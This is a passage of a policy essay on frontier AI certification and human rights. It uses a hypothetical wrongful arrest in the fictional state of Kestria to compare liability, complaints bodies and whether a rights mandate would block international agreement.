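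| Multistakeholder or self-regulatory | Whatever its rules promise, plus any duty under national law | Its complaints process, or a court where it is based | Suspension of the certificate, and perhaps damages |
| Hybrid | Depends on its legal form and who made the decision | The public regulator for legal duties, the body itself for its own rules | An order or fine, with compensation only if national law provides it |

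A private certifier may therefore be easier to sue than one run by states, because it has no immunity. But courts might decide that it owed Dara no duty, and it would not have to offer her a complaints process. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that any system of AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. SAFA's founders are planning it without a government supervisor, so if it ignored Dara, she would have nobody above it to appeal to. Shared votes on a hybrid board could make it hard for her to find out who was responsible.

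Her position is much worse if Kestria's police meant to target the minority all along. A claim against them is of little use if the courts do what the government tells them. If the model is hosted, the developer can still cut off access, and its home state could order it to, but international law generally doesn't require that state to act. If the software runs on a downloaded copy of the model, nobody outside Kestria can switch it off.

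### Where should the duty sit?

One option is to leave human rights to states. They have courts, can order compensation and already have binding obligations, so a certifier could concentrate on testing models. This makes sense where the courts are independent, but it fails when the state is the abuser or when the company that could stop the harm is based in a country that doesn't regulate what its companies do abroad.

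Making rights checks part of certification would help prevent harm, because the developer would have to pass them before release. An assessor could have asked for error rates by ethnic group and noticed the unanswered letter. But a certificate can create false confidence even when it covers rights. In 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after the Italian firm RINA certified it under a standard that covers workers' safety. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but locked exits and barred windows had trapped workers inside.

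A certificate for frontier AI should therefore make only a limited claim about human rights. An assessor can check whether the developer carried out due diligence, consulted people at risk and answered serious complaints, but can't honestly certify that a general-purpose model will respect everyone's rights in every use.

A separate complaints body would hear from the people harmed, and could uncover problems that nobody had thought to test for. When the Gujarat villagers complained, the IFC's ombudsman criticised the IFC's supervision of the project but could not order a remedy, and the villagers went to court. A complaints body for AI would need the power to obtain the assessor's files, publish its findings and suspend a certificate if the developer had ignored a serious warning. A fund financed by developers' fees could pay victims while courts decided who should reimburse the fund.

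The United Nations criteria for complaint mechanisms would also help someone like Dara. People should know the process exists, be able to use it in their own language and have a clear timetable. They should also get access to advice and evidence, because a wrongly arrested nurse can't analyse a frontier model by herself. She should still be able to sue, since companies could otherwise use a weak complaints process to keep cases out of court.

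The complaints body adds the most to what already exists of the three approaches, because it could help a victim whose state was hostile and whose complaint the certificate did not cover. It should be independent of the certifier's management, which would not want to admit a mistake. States would keep their duties, since only a state can release Dara or dismiss the officer who arrested her.

### Would a rights mandate prevent agreement?

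Bayer would leave human rights out of a global AI body's charter, arguing that international organisations cooperate better when they avoid discussing values. Her example is IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. If a broad rights mandate kept China or the United States out, a certifier might fail to protect anyone from the worst dangers.

But leaving rights out would not guarantee agreement. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure. States can disagree about AI without arguing about rights,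 though a dispute about rights could still have made the vote more divided.

Bayer's concern is most convincing when applied to a certifier that would judge governments' whole human-rights records. A duty to hear complaints about the certifier's own work is much less ambitious, and it could start with rights that governments don't dispute. The United States and China, like most countries, have ratified the UN convention against racial discrimination. They interpret it differently and might still object to an outsider investigating their police, but they could not say that Dara's complaint rested on a principle they had never accepted.
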